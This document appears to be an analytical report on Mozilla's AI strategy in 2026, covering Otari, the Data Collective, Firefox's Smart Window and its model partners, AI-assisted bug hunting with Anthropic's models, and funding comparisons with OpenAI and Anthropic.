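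In late 2026 Otari was still an immature product. Mozilla.ai ran an online contest from 28 October to 11 November in which 252 people registered and 98 submitted a project built on Otari. *What Devs Wilding Hackathon taught us about Otari* (Rein, 2026) described the bugs that participants helped to fix. A single request could exceed the customer's spending limit. When an agent used tools several times in one request, Otari might count only the last step. If a guardrail failed to reach a decision, Otari let the request through. These bugs affected the features a company would buy Otari for. Outsiders repaired many of them within two weeks, which reflects well on open-source development, but a cautious bank would probably wait another year before adopting the product.

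### Whether interchangeable providers hurt the closed ones

Mozilla wants these tools to make customers less dependent on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, a company might pay $10,000 a month for a closed model when an open one could do the same work for $4,000. If rewriting and retesting its programs cost $60,000, the savings would take ten months to cover it, and many managers would not bother. If Otari cut that cost to $20,000, it would take a little over three months. One contestant, whom Rein names only as Hari, built a program that examines an application's real traffic, identifies requests that could move from expensive closed models to open-weight ones, and writes the instructions for Otari to make the change.

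But the tools make it just as easy to switch between closed models, and their makers often demonstrate them that way. In *Show HN*, AMeckes presented any-llm to other programmers on behalf of its developers by replacing a GPT-4 model with a Claude 3 model. A setup example on Otari's home page uses Otari to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Claude model. Spending limits and audit records also remove two reasons a cautious company might have for avoiding closed models, so Otari could increase the amount such a company pays Anthropic.

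Competition among closed providers could even hurt open models. If easier switching forced OpenAI and Anthropic to cut their prices, the company in the example might pay $6,000 a month for the closed model instead of $10,000. Moving to the open model would then save only $2,000 a month, so even the cheaper move would take ten months to pay off. The company would be better off but still paying for a closed model.

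Dickerson thinks that the differences between the best models are shrinking and that many models are already good enough for many tasks. He concludes that "control is the new moat", meaning that companies will gain a lasting advantage from managing their models well, whichever ones they use. If he is right, customers with a gateway will drift towards the cheapest adequate model, which will often be open. But if the best closed models stay clearly ahead in the most valuable work, customers will use the same gateway to send that work to closed models. He was selling a gateway when he wrote this, so his confidence is not strong evidence. Mozilla.ai does encourage customers to use open-weight models, because it builds its coding subscriptions around them and its sales calls include an assessment of where they could save money. It could show whether this is working by publishing the share of Otari's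 traffic that goes to open-weight models.

An older tool, llamafile, avoids the problem altogether by packaging an open model and the software to run it in a single file. Users download the file and open it on an ordinary computer, without installing anything or relying on a provider. Mozilla released llamafile in 2023, and Mozilla.ai later took it over. It has more than 24,000 stars on GitHub, over ten times as many as any-llm, so Mozilla.ai's most popular tool doesn't need closed providers at all. However, it can only run models that fit on a personal computer, and there is no obvious way to charge for it.

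Octonous is for office workers and has a looser connection with open models. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and Octonous carries it out across the user's other applications, asking for approval before each action. It appears to be the commercial product that Dickerson had promised. In January 2026 Mozilla said it would launch an agent platform "optimized for building on open source AI". Yet on its home page in October, titled *We're building a future where AI works for you*, Mozilla.ai invited customers to choose the model they already worked with, which in most offices is a closed one.

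### From Common Voice to the Data Collective

The Mozilla Data Collective grew out of a complaint about openness. For eight years volunteers had recorded speech for Common Voice, and Mozilla had released the recordings under the CC-0 licence, which lets anyone use them for any purpose without payment or credit. By late 2025 the collection held more than 30,000 hours of speech. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025), developers had used the recordings to detect faked audio, to translate between doctors and patients, and to build a voice chatbot that explains land rights to women in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

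The spread of generative AI made some contributors less willing to give their data away. Communities began to ask who benefited when a few large, secretive companies absorbed open data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). Some still preferred a fully open licence, but others wanted credit, control or payment, which Common Voice could not offer. It also could not accept data sets that communities had collected themselves, as Common Voice's *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective* explained.

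Mozilla put a first version of the new platform online in September 2025 and launched it officially that November. According to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the Mozilla Foundation and GFOSS, a Greek open-source society, the platform also took over the work of the Data Futures Lab, another Foundation programme. Since October 2025, the platform has been the only official source of Common Voice's data. Developers now need an account and must accept terms of service to download recordings that volunteers had donated for unrestricted use.

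Suppose a radio station in Cameroon owns 200 hours of recorded oral histories. It uploads them with a datasheet that describes where they came from and what they are suitable for. The Collective reviews the station and the data, and rejects copyrighted material if the uploader does not hold the rights. The station can then release the recordings openly, require credit, allow only research or teaching, limit use to certain countries, or charge a fee. It can also choose to approve each person who wants a copy. If it charges $10,000, the buyer pays $10,500 and the Collective keeps the extra $500.

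Many owners still choose open terms. The data sets on Mozilla Data Collective include 40 hours of conversation in Welsh and English from Bangor and a word list in Torwali, a language of northern Pakistan. Anyone may use and share either one if they follow conditions such as releasing adapted versions on the same terms.

Restricted terms are harder to enforce. The Foundation lists watermarks, tags specific to each user and data poisoning among its safeguards. A tag could reveal which customer had leaked a copy. It would be much less useful if a company licensed recordings for research and then trained a commercial product on them, because it is rarely possible to tell what a finished model was trained on. The radio station would have to suspect the breach, prove it and pay for a lawsuit. Even so, it is better off with a signed agreement than if a company had copied its recordings from the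 web.

Charging for data also creates a problem for an alliance of open developers. A volunteer project might not be able to afford the $10,000 that OpenAI could easily pay. A project that did pay could still meet the strict definition of open-source AI by telling others where to license the same recordings, but anyone who wanted to rebuild its model would have to pay too. Data owners can reduce this problem by charging companies but not researchers. The Collective's principles require it to leave that decision to the owners, so it cannot guarantee that its data will help open models more than closed ones.

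### The Collective's money

At its launch in November 2025, the Collective offered over 300 data sets in 286 languages. By May 2026, according to Mozilla Foundation (2026), more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 data sets, and by September the collection covered more than 450 languages. The Collective introduced paid licences on 30 July. The first sellers included Pangeanic, TAUS and Karya, according to Mozilla Data Collective (2026). Pangeanic and TAUS are established language-data businesses, so the paid part of the platform began with professional suppliers as well as the communities Mozilla had designed it for.

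On 18 September the Collective announced that it had raised $5 million. The money may have come from the Foundation, which had committed up to $10 million and paid out half of it by May, leaving exactly $5 million. E.M. Lewis-Jong, the founder and chief executive, had told SiliconANGLE in June that the company would not "get to exist" if it missed its "mission stage gates". Stage gates are agreed targets that a company must reach before its funder releases more money. In *Mozilla Data Collective Raises $5M to Scale a More Equitable Data Ecosystem*, the Collective linked the funding to rapid growth and to exceeding its "annualised revenue milestone", which would fit the release of a second instalment. The matching sums could also be a coincidence. If new investors provided the money, it would be the first substantial outside funding for any of Mozilla's own AI companies.

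The revenue claim is weak evidence in either case. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's income multiplied by twelve, so one good month of $20,000 becomes $240,000 a year. Paid licensing had been running for only seven weeks, and the company and its funder can set a milestone as low as they like.

A 5% fee also needs a large volume of sales to cover costs. If the Collective employed 20 people at a total cost of $3 million a year, buyers would have to spend $60 million a year on licences for the fee to cover it. The platform has a few hundred data sets, most of them free, so its sales are probably far below that. It may do better by finding or commissioning data for particular customers, since its search assistant already lets developers request data sets they cannot find elsewhere.

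Demand for such data is growing among the companies Mozilla hopes to counter. In September the Gates Foundation brought together 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in neglected languages. The partners aim to reach more than 3 billion people over five years (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). Google already funds a project to record over 150,000 hours of speech across India, about five times as much as Common Voice had gathered worldwide by late 2025. The coalition could bring the Collective large customers, or it could produce so much free data that few people need to buy any. In either case, speakers of small languages would benefit and closed models would improve.

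The Collective is a British company with its social purpose written into its governance. It is a subsidiary of Mozilla.org, and Mozilla's chief operating officer sits on its board, though the Foundation calls it "standalone".

### Grants and the layoffs of 2024

Mozilla says it has invested $125 million in "philanthropic programs" since 2020, or between $20 million and $25 million a year. Only a small part of that can have gone to outsiders as grants. The group's audited accounts list $6.4 million in grants and fellowships in 2023 and $2.2 million in 2024. Even at the 2023 rate, six years of grants and fellowships would total about $38 million, less than a third of the $125 million. The rest presumably paid for the Foundation's own staff, campaigns, research and events. This is legitimate charitable spending, but a reader of Mozilla's January report could easily assume that the whole $125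 million went to public-interest technologists.

The fall in 2024 may partly reflect timing, because American accounting rules generally require a charity to record a multi-year grant in full when it promises the money unconditionally. But the Foundation also cut its staff that year. TechCrunch reported in November that it had laid off 30% of its employees and closed its advocacy and global programmes divisions. The Foundation had about 120 employees at the time, so about 36 people lost their jobs. A spokesman said it was reorganising its teams to become more agile and would end some of its past work to concentrate on the rest. Nabiha Syed, the executive director, told staff that advocacy would continue in a different form.

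Neither of them blamed a shortage of money. Still, the Foundation spent $4 million more than it took in that year, and cutting 36 jobs at $150,000 each would save over $5 million a year. The group could easily have covered the gap from its investment income, and its reserves were growing, but Mozilla chose to shrink its charity.

By May 2026, the Foundation had put $5 million into building a company, the Data Collective. This was more than twice what the entire Mozilla group gave in grants and fellowships in 2024.

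Mozilla has also started new programmes for outsiders. Its fellowships support individuals, such as Pindo's founder. Its incubator, launched in November 2025, supports small teams that have a prototype but no lasting source of income. *Good tech needs more runway* (Mozilla Foundation, 2025) describes this stage as a "valley of death" for good projects. The teams receive a grant, coaching and introductions to funders, and in return must work in public and share their data and lessons.

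Only some of the work concerns AI models directly. The first four teams were an Argentine group whose tool lets communities expose bias in language models, a French group that measures the carbon footprint of software, an American group that uses satellite images to track methane, and a Paraguayan group that forecasts air quality in Asunción.

The next group, the Democracy x AI cohort, has a clearer connection to Mozilla's plan. The Foundation designed it for ten projects on subjects such as reliable information, accountability for algorithms and public participation in government. Each receives $50,000, and two finalists receive a further $250,000 each, for a total of $1 million over 24 months. $50,000 would pay one experienced engineer for a few months, so most of the projects can test an idea but can hardly sustain it. A finalist's $300,000 might support two or three people for a year.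 That is about as much as a small company gets from Mozilla Ventures, but finalists don't have to give up any shares.

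## Firefox and Thunderbird: where most of the money goes

Mozilla budgeted about four-fifths of its 2026 spending for its core products, chiefly Firefox and Thunderbird, which makes sense because Firefox earns most of its money. Firefox is also by far Mozilla's largest channel for bringing an AI model to the public.

### Why the browser comes first

Mozilla's royalties in 2024 came to roughly $2.50 for each of Firefox's 200 million or so monthly users. If a tenth of those users left, Mozilla could lose more income than the Foundation spends in total. Firefox also needs constant work to stay usable, because websites keep changing and attackers keep looking for security flaws. If Mozilla moved half of the browser's budget into AI, it would risk losing the income that funds its AI work.

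If MZLA, the company that makes Thunderbird, spends about what it earns, Thunderbird accounts for little more than 2% of the core budget, and nearly all the rest goes to Firefox and the smaller products around it.

Mozilla has published conflicting figures for how many people use Firefox. In January it put the number at over 200 million, and The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* gave about the same monthly figure in June 2026. Mozilla has also reported 145 million monthly users. The two figures may cover different devices or dates. If the lower one is right, Mozilla's audience for AI is more than a quarter smaller than it usually claims.

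Firefox has just over 2% of the browser market, according to The Next Web, compared with 70% for Google's Chrome and 16% for Apple's Safari. Google can therefore promote its own Gemini models in a browser with more than 30 times Firefox's share.

### What Smart Window does

Mozilla's main AI product in Firefox is Smart Window, a browsing window with a built-in assistant. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Firefox Enters AI Browser Race With New Opt-In Mode* reports that Mozilla announced it in November 2025 as "AI Window", a third type of window alongside classic and private. Under its new name, it began reaching users in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150 in April 2026. It was still in beta in late September, when Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) described its page summaries, research tools and tab grouping.

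Suppose someone who has been shopping for a tent asks which of last week's tents was the lightest. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* explains what happens next:

1. A small model on the user's computer decides whether the request is a web search or a question for the assistant. A search goes to the user's search engine.
2. For a question, Firefox checks the titles and addresses in the browsing history, opens the relevant pages in the background and adds their contents to the prompt. It may also add "Memories", which are notes about the user's interests.
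3. Firefox sends the whole prompt to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to an outside language model. The model's operator sees Mozilla's internet address instead of the user's.
4. If the model lacks the information, Mozilla queries an outside search index without identifying the user. The index comes from Exa, a company that builds search for AI systems.
5. The answer appears along with the Memories that Firefox put in the prompt, so the user can switch them off and ask again.

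Most of the work thus happens on servers, which receive page contents from the user's computer. Firefox stores memories on the device, and the privacy site Techlore praised Smart Window for keeping context there. But by default a Mozilla server creates the memories from the user's activity in classic and smart windows, but not private ones. Mozilla says it does not keep this information after processing it.

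Smart Window is optional and requires a Mozilla account, but its default settings share a lot of data once people try it. When the Linux news site It's FOSS tested it in May, the boxes that let Smart Window learn from chats and from browsing across Firefox were already ticked on the setup screen.

Some of Firefox's simpler AI features run entirely on the device, including one that describes images for blind people who use screen readers. Hidde, a web developer who is unconvinced by chatbots and summaries in a browser, found most of these features sensible and approved of Mozilla's use of local models for privacy and sustainability.

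### Which models Firefox offers

When Mozilla described its plans for an AI mode in December 2025, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the new chief executive of Mozilla Corporation, promised a choice of several models and said, as quoted by Techzine, "We’re not incentivized to push one model or the other." These are the main options that Mozilla has offered during 2026:

| Where in Firefox | Model or chatbot | Maker | Type |
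|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Window, "Fast" | Gemini Flash Lite | Google | Closed |
| Smart Window, "Flexible" | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | Open-weight |
| Smart Window, "Personalized" | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | Open-weight |
| Smart Window, since September | Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | Open-weight |
| Smart Window, custom | Any compatible model | The user decides | Either |
| Sidebar | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Le Chat | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral | Chatbot services |

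The first three were the choices in May, according to Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window*. To pick models, Mozilla tests them on browsing tasks such as summarising and comparing products, checks how they handle harmful content, and considers what they cost to run. It also limits each person's daily use of the assistant.

Two of those three models had open weights, which fits Mozilla's aims, but all three came from giant companies. The sidebar is tied even more closely to the closed providers. It lets people use a chatbot they already have beside a web page, and in September Mozilla's *AI on your terms* listed the four services in the table. A subscriber to Claude or ChatGPT can therefore keep using a closed model without leaving Firefox, which may be convenient but does nothing to move anyone towards an open one.

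The custom option lets technically skilled users connect Smart Window to another provider or to a model on their own computer, as Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* explains. Their prompts then bypass Mozilla's server. Few people are likely to do this, since setup takes some knowledge and Mozilla warns that Smart Window may not work as expected.

### The Mistral partnership

On 16 September 2026 Mozilla (2026) announced that it was bringing Mistral Small 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, to Smart Window. It added the model in the United States and Canada and opened the Smart Window beta to France, with support for French. Mistral Small 4 also became the recommended option in both North American countries, according to *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe* (Belfiore, 2026). Britain and Germany were due to follow later in the year.

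Mistral supplies the model, tunes its models on regional languages and dialects, and agrees not to keep users' data, while Mozilla brings the browser, the assistant and the users. Mistral summed up the case for the deal as "Open technology needs open distribution", and described the partnership as a way to reach consumers, since it has traditionally sold to businesses.

A recommendation can be worth a lot to a smaller company because many people do not compare models. The reviewer at It's FOSS chose the "Personalized" option by accident, without noticing that its model came from OpenAI. If a professional software reviewer can miss the maker's name, most users probably will too. If five million people tried Smart Window and chose evenly among four models, each maker would get 1.25 million users. If 60% accepted a recommendation instead, the recommended maker would get at least three million.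 Google's payments for default placement depend on the same habit.

Mistral would gain less from these users than Google gains from people who search. It receives their questions through Mozilla's server, without knowing who they are, and cannot store their conversations to improve its models. These privacy protections therefore make Smart Window less useful for helping Mistral catch up with larger rivals.

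Neither company has published financial terms. Google pays Mozilla for searches because it can show advertisements beside the results, but an AI model's answer costs money and may bring in no revenue. Mozilla may therefore be paying Mistral, or Mistral may be providing the model cheaply to win users. If Mistral were paying for its recommended place, Enzor-DeMeo's statement that Mozilla had no incentive to favour one model would no longer be true.

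Mozilla had already chosen a Mistral model once because of price. In September 2025 it introduced Shake to Summarize, which summarizes a web page when the user shakes an iPhone, and it used an earlier Mistral Small model for the feature. Mozilla's *Under the hood* lists what Google's cloud service charged for the candidate models that November. Mistral Small cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, compared with $0.30 and $2.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

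At those prices, a question with 5,000 tokens of web pages and a 500-token answer would cost $0.00065 with Mistral Small and $0.00275 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who asked five such questions a day would cost Mozilla about $1.20 a year with the first model and $5 with the second. The average Firefox user brings in about $2.50 a year in royalties. A cheap model could thus leave Mozilla with a profit on such a user, while a more expensive one could turn the same person into a loss. (Smart Window uses a cheaper version of Gemini, and Mistral Small 4 may have a different price from its predecessor.)

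The loss could be larger if the assistant replaces searches. Mozilla can earn a royalty when Firefox's on-device model classifies a request as a search, but has to arrange for an answer when the model classifies it as a question. If ten million people asked five questions a day, the answers would cost about $12 million a year at the old Mistral Small price, not counting any lost search income. Mozilla could afford that, but the assistant has no obvious income of its own.

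In its September announcement, Mozilla called the partnership's product an "open-source AI model alternative". A year earlier it had been more careful, and conceded that the older Mistral Small was not "fully open source". Whether the model is fully open source makes little practical difference to most Firefox users, because it runs on a server either way, but it matters more to Mozilla's claim that it is helping open-source AI succeed.

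### What users object to

Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive on 16 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025). In his first post he looked forward to turning Firefox into a modern AI browser, and many users were furious. One argued in an open letter on Reddit, summarised by PhoneArena, that Firefox did not need AI features and that Mozilla should concentrate on the features that mattered and fix what was broken. Maruccia also described an unhappy community in *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback*.

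Some critics oppose generative AI altogether, while others want Mozilla to fund only core browser technology, as Fast Company Middle East noted. A switch that turns AI off could satisfy someone who does not want to see it, but it does not address the second group's objection, because engineers have already spent time building the AI features.

Mozilla's reply to both groups is that people should choose. The off switch it had promised arrived in Firefox 148, in late February 2026, in a settings section called "AI controls". It also blocks pop-ups that advertise AI features. People can instead turn off translation, image descriptions, tab suggestions and link previews one by one. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, credited users' feedback for the design in Mozilla's *Ajit Varma on Firefox's new AI controls*. Enzor-DeMeo told CNET that Mozilla had already planned the switch and that he brought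 it forward because of the complaints.

By June, only 1% of users had turned everything off, and another 3% had turned off some features, according to The Next Web. Out of 200 million users, that would be two million and six million people. The Next Web inferred that most people who demanded the switch either never used it or found some features worth keeping.

The figures show that the angriest users are a small minority, but they are weak evidence of whether the other 96% want AI in their browser. Most people never change their settings, and many may not have noticed the new features. Smart Window appears only when someone asks for it, so people who dislike it can ignore it. Mozilla presumably counts how many people have turned AI off through the usage data Firefox sends back, and people who object to AI on privacy grounds are more likely to have disabled that reporting. Some critics may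 also have left for another browser.

The number of people who regularly use Smart Window would be a better measure, but Mozilla does not appear to have published it. Mozilla has released figures for Firefox's free VPN, which hides browsing from the local network. A month after its launch in 2026, the VPN had 1.5 million sign-ups and about 800,000 active users.

Mozilla budgets four times as much for core products as for AI, so the charge that it neglects them is hard to support. It added vertical tabs and tab groups to Firefox in 2025, and planned a full redesign for autumn 2026 that would load pages up to 9% faster. Critics have a stronger case when they say the money has not made more people want Firefox. The browser's market share is tiny after years of heavy spending, although it began falling well before Mozilla turned to AI.

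The double bottom line gives users another reason to be suspicious. Mozilla needs income from sources other than search, and AI companies would probably pay for access to Firefox's users, so Mozilla could add a feature to the browser because it brings in money. Varma rejects the comparison with AI companies that make browsers to promote their models. "But we’re not building an AI company," he said in *Ajit Varma on the Future of Firefox and the Open Web*. That is true of Mozilla Corporation, though its parent also owns Mozilla.ai. Mozilla's assurances would be easier to believe if it disclosed whether any AI companies pay it to offer their models.

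### AI in Thunderbird, and Thunderbolt

MZLA has been more cautious about adding AI to Thunderbird. For 2026 it planned to experiment with Thunderbird Assist, a set of privacy-focused AI tools that users would have to switch on. Caution makes sense because emails contain private information from people who never agreed to share it with an AI model, and because donors who dislike AI can stop giving to MZLA.

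Thunderbolt, MZLA's AI product for businesses, does not depend on donors in the same way. It and Thunderbird Pro, a paid email hosting service, could bring in regular income. MZLA would need about $13 million more a year to pass Mozilla's $25 million target for outside revenue. If it charged companies $10 a month per employee, that would take about 108,000 paying users. This is about 0.5% of Thunderbird's roughly 20 million users, but people who chose a free email program at home have little say over what their employer buys. MZLA would also have to sell to companies that already get AI tools from Microsoft or Google along with their email.

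### Finding bugs with Anthropic's models

In 2026, Anthropic's closed models found several hundred security flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla fixed them before it knew of anyone using them in an attack. This was Mozilla's largest measurable success with AI that year, and it depended on a company that Mozilla hopes to counter.

Anthropic wanted a harder test for its Claude Opus 4.6 model and chose Firefox because it is complex and among the best-tested open-source programs. Claude reported its first new flaw after twenty minutes. Over two weeks, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 security vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Anthropic approached Mozilla first, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Axios (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's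 AI*, 2026).

Anthropic also asked Claude to turn the flaws into working attacks. Claude succeeded with two of them after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both attacks worked only in a test version of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that stops a malicious website from reaching the rest of the computer.

Mozilla then built its own system around the models. Each copy of the model searches one file for a bug and writes a small test to trigger it. Running the test shows whether the bug is real, which filters out most of the plausible but false reports that had made earlier AI tools useless. The system also discards duplicates and passes the remaining results to engineers.

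In April 2026 Mozilla ran this system with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had then made available only to a handful of organisations. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number extraordinary. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the details:

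- Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.
- Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.
- Outside researchers reported 41 of the 423. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them with Mythos, so the model was responsible for nearly three-quarters of the month's total.

A single high-severity bug is rarely enough to take over a computer, because attackers usually have to combine several. Some attempted attacks also failed against defences Mozilla had added in earlier years. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, was confident that defenders could "finally find them all". His engineers were more guarded and wrote in May that they had not yet worked through all the bugs.

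It would have been irresponsible for Mozilla to refuse this help, because attackers can use similar models and Firefox's users would have been at greater risk. The work also doesn't tie Mozilla to Anthropic permanently, since Mozilla's engineers describe changing the model in their system as trivial. They found roughly 37 of April's bugs with models other than Mythos, although those models may have included older ones from Anthropic.

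Still, the episode weakens the argument that open models are already good enough. Mozilla turned to a closed model to secure its most important product, and Anthropic gained a demanding test and excellent publicity. Mozilla could measure how much it needs Anthropic by running the same search on the old code with an open-weight model and counting how many of the 271 bugs that model finds.

Mozilla also got access to Mythos because Anthropic chose to give it, and Mozilla's plan is meant to reduce that kind of power over others' technology. Mozilla had enough staff to benefit from the access, with more than 100 people contributing code to the repairs. Most open-source projects have small teams, and in April few had either the model or enough engineers to fix hundreds of bugs in a month.

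## Whether sums this small can counter OpenAI and Anthropic

Mozilla's entire reserves would pay for about a week of OpenAI's or Anthropic's operations, and its AI budget for 2026 would pay for less than a day. Mozilla concedes that both companies can outspend it, but argues that a small funder can still change a market by helping many others to build, as it believes it did with Firefox in the 2000s. Firefox did break a monopoly on a modest budget, but it had advantages that open AI projects mostly lack. Other funders already pay for much of what Mozilla wants to support.

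### The gap in money

When Mozilla published its plan in January 2026, OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion, according to PitchBook figures reported by Storyboard18. Both totals have since multiplied.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Most of it came from three companies. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced the first part of the round, lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. In November OpenAI began another round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had raised $15 billion by the middle of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That makes about $197 billion in all, although investors may not have paid everything they promised.

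Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion when it filed to go public in October, according to the filing, cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). In November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the public sale at $81.3 billion. Oreskovic's figure of $79.4 billion is probably the same sum after the banks' fees. The public sale and the partners' purchases bring Anthropic's total to about $248 billion.

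| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised, or reserves | About $197 billion | About $248 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion | No shares for sale |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | About $0.15 billion |
| Costs, same months | $20.9 billion | $17.5 billion | About $0.16 billion |
| Costs per day | $227 million | $190 million | $1.8 million |
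| Time Mozilla's AI budget would cover | 14 hours | 16 hours | – |
| Time Mozilla's reserves would cover | 6 days | 7 days | – |

Mozilla's revenue here is a quarter of its 2024 income before investment returns, and its costs are based on its 2026 budget. Anthropic's valuation is based on the offer price. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower market value despite the higher share price, presumably because that figure excludes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

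Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. With the November proceeds included, Anthropic has about 170 times as much money as Mozilla.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's figure is its revenue plus an "adjusted" loss of $10.9 billion, which *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) took from a *Wall Street Journal* report. Anthropic's figure includes all its operating expenses, among them $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations, which is more than Mozilla's reserves. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15%, which excludes that item and the cost of paying staff in shares, implies costs of about $14.4 billion. Mozilla's AI budget would cover 20 hours of those costs, and its reserves would cover nine days.

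The gap has also widened quickly. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to figures relayed by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. At that rate, Mozilla's AI budget would have covered about 33 hours of OpenAI's spending.

Computing is the largest expense. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That is about $62 million a day, so Mozilla's AI budget would have paid for two days. Anthropic has since committed to spending about $895 billion in future years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI had more than $665 billion of such commitments in July (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

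These commitments could become a weakness. Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel about 70%, by value, of the contracts it disclosed in October, so it must pay even if customers do not come. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If growth stalled for long, either company might have to raise its prices, which would make open models look more attractive.

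For now, however, both companies can afford to cut prices. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. Price cuts and discounts then reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic gave up more than four times Mozilla's yearly AI budget in one quarter to keep its prices competitive.

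### Mozilla's argument, step by step

Mozilla's case does not depend on closing this gap. Put as a series of claims, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A handful of companies dominate AI, and this concentration is harmful.
2. A challenger can loosen their hold without matching their spending, if enough independent companies, nonprofits and developers build on open technology.
3. Firefox and the open web did this to Internet Explorer.
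4. AI is similar enough to the browser market of the 2000s for the same approach to work.
5. Mozilla's money makes the open ecosystem noticeably larger or better than it would otherwise be.

Mozilla states the first three more or less openly. It needs the other two as well, but gives much less support for them.

The claim about concentration is fair, though the leading companies compete much harder than Microsoft had to in 2003. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI responded with new models and steep price cuts. This rivalry already gives customers some of the choice Mozilla wants for them, but it does not give them models they can keep, inspect or run themselves.

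The claim that a challenger need not match its rivals' spending is partly right. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and the nonprofit that hosts it never had a budget like Microsoft's. But Linux also had wealthy corporate backers. IBM alone said it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, because free server software helped it sell computers and services. The organisation at the centre of an open ecosystem can be small if some members are large and have their own reasons to pay.

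### How Firefox beat Internet Explorer

In mid-2004 Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 95% of the browser market. Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 that November. The market shares below for 2004 come from WebSideStory, which measured American web traffic, and those for 2009 and 2011 from StatCounter, which measured it worldwide:

| Date | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Mozilla's yearly spending |
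|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2004 | About 95% | A few per cent | Under $10 million |
| Late 2009 | About 57% | About 32% | $61 million |
| Late 2011 | About 41% | About 25% | $145 million |
| 2026 | Retired | Just over 2% | $650 million (budget) |

Other firms counted differently, and Net Applications put Firefox's peak nearer to 25%. On any of these measures, Firefox took a large part of the market from Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, in about five years. Mozilla spent only about $170 million from 2005 to 2009. Its AI budget for 2026 is more than it spent in any of those years, even after inflation. If $60 million a year was enough to take that much of the market from Microsoft, $130 million does not sound hopeless.

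That figure excludes the work Firefox inherited from Netscape and AOL. Netscape, which had lost to Internet Explorer, published its browser's code in 1998. AOL bought Netscape and paid engineers to rewrite much of that code until 2003, when it gave the new Mozilla Foundation $2 million and laid off most of the remaining staff. Firefox therefore started with five years of commercial work that Mozilla could not have paid for itself.

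Mozilla also benefited from Microsoft's neglect of Internet Explorer. In 1999 Microsoft had about 1,000 people working on the browser and was spending around $100 million a year on it, but it largely stopped development after winning the browser market. It released version 6 in 2001 and version 7 in 2006. In between, Firefox offered tabs, a pop-up blocker and better protection from malicious websites. In 2004 an American government security team listed switching browsers among the ways to avoid an attack on Internet Explorer. Microsoft's neglect was probably Mozilla's biggest advantage, because it gave ordinary people a reason to switch that had nothing to do with openness.

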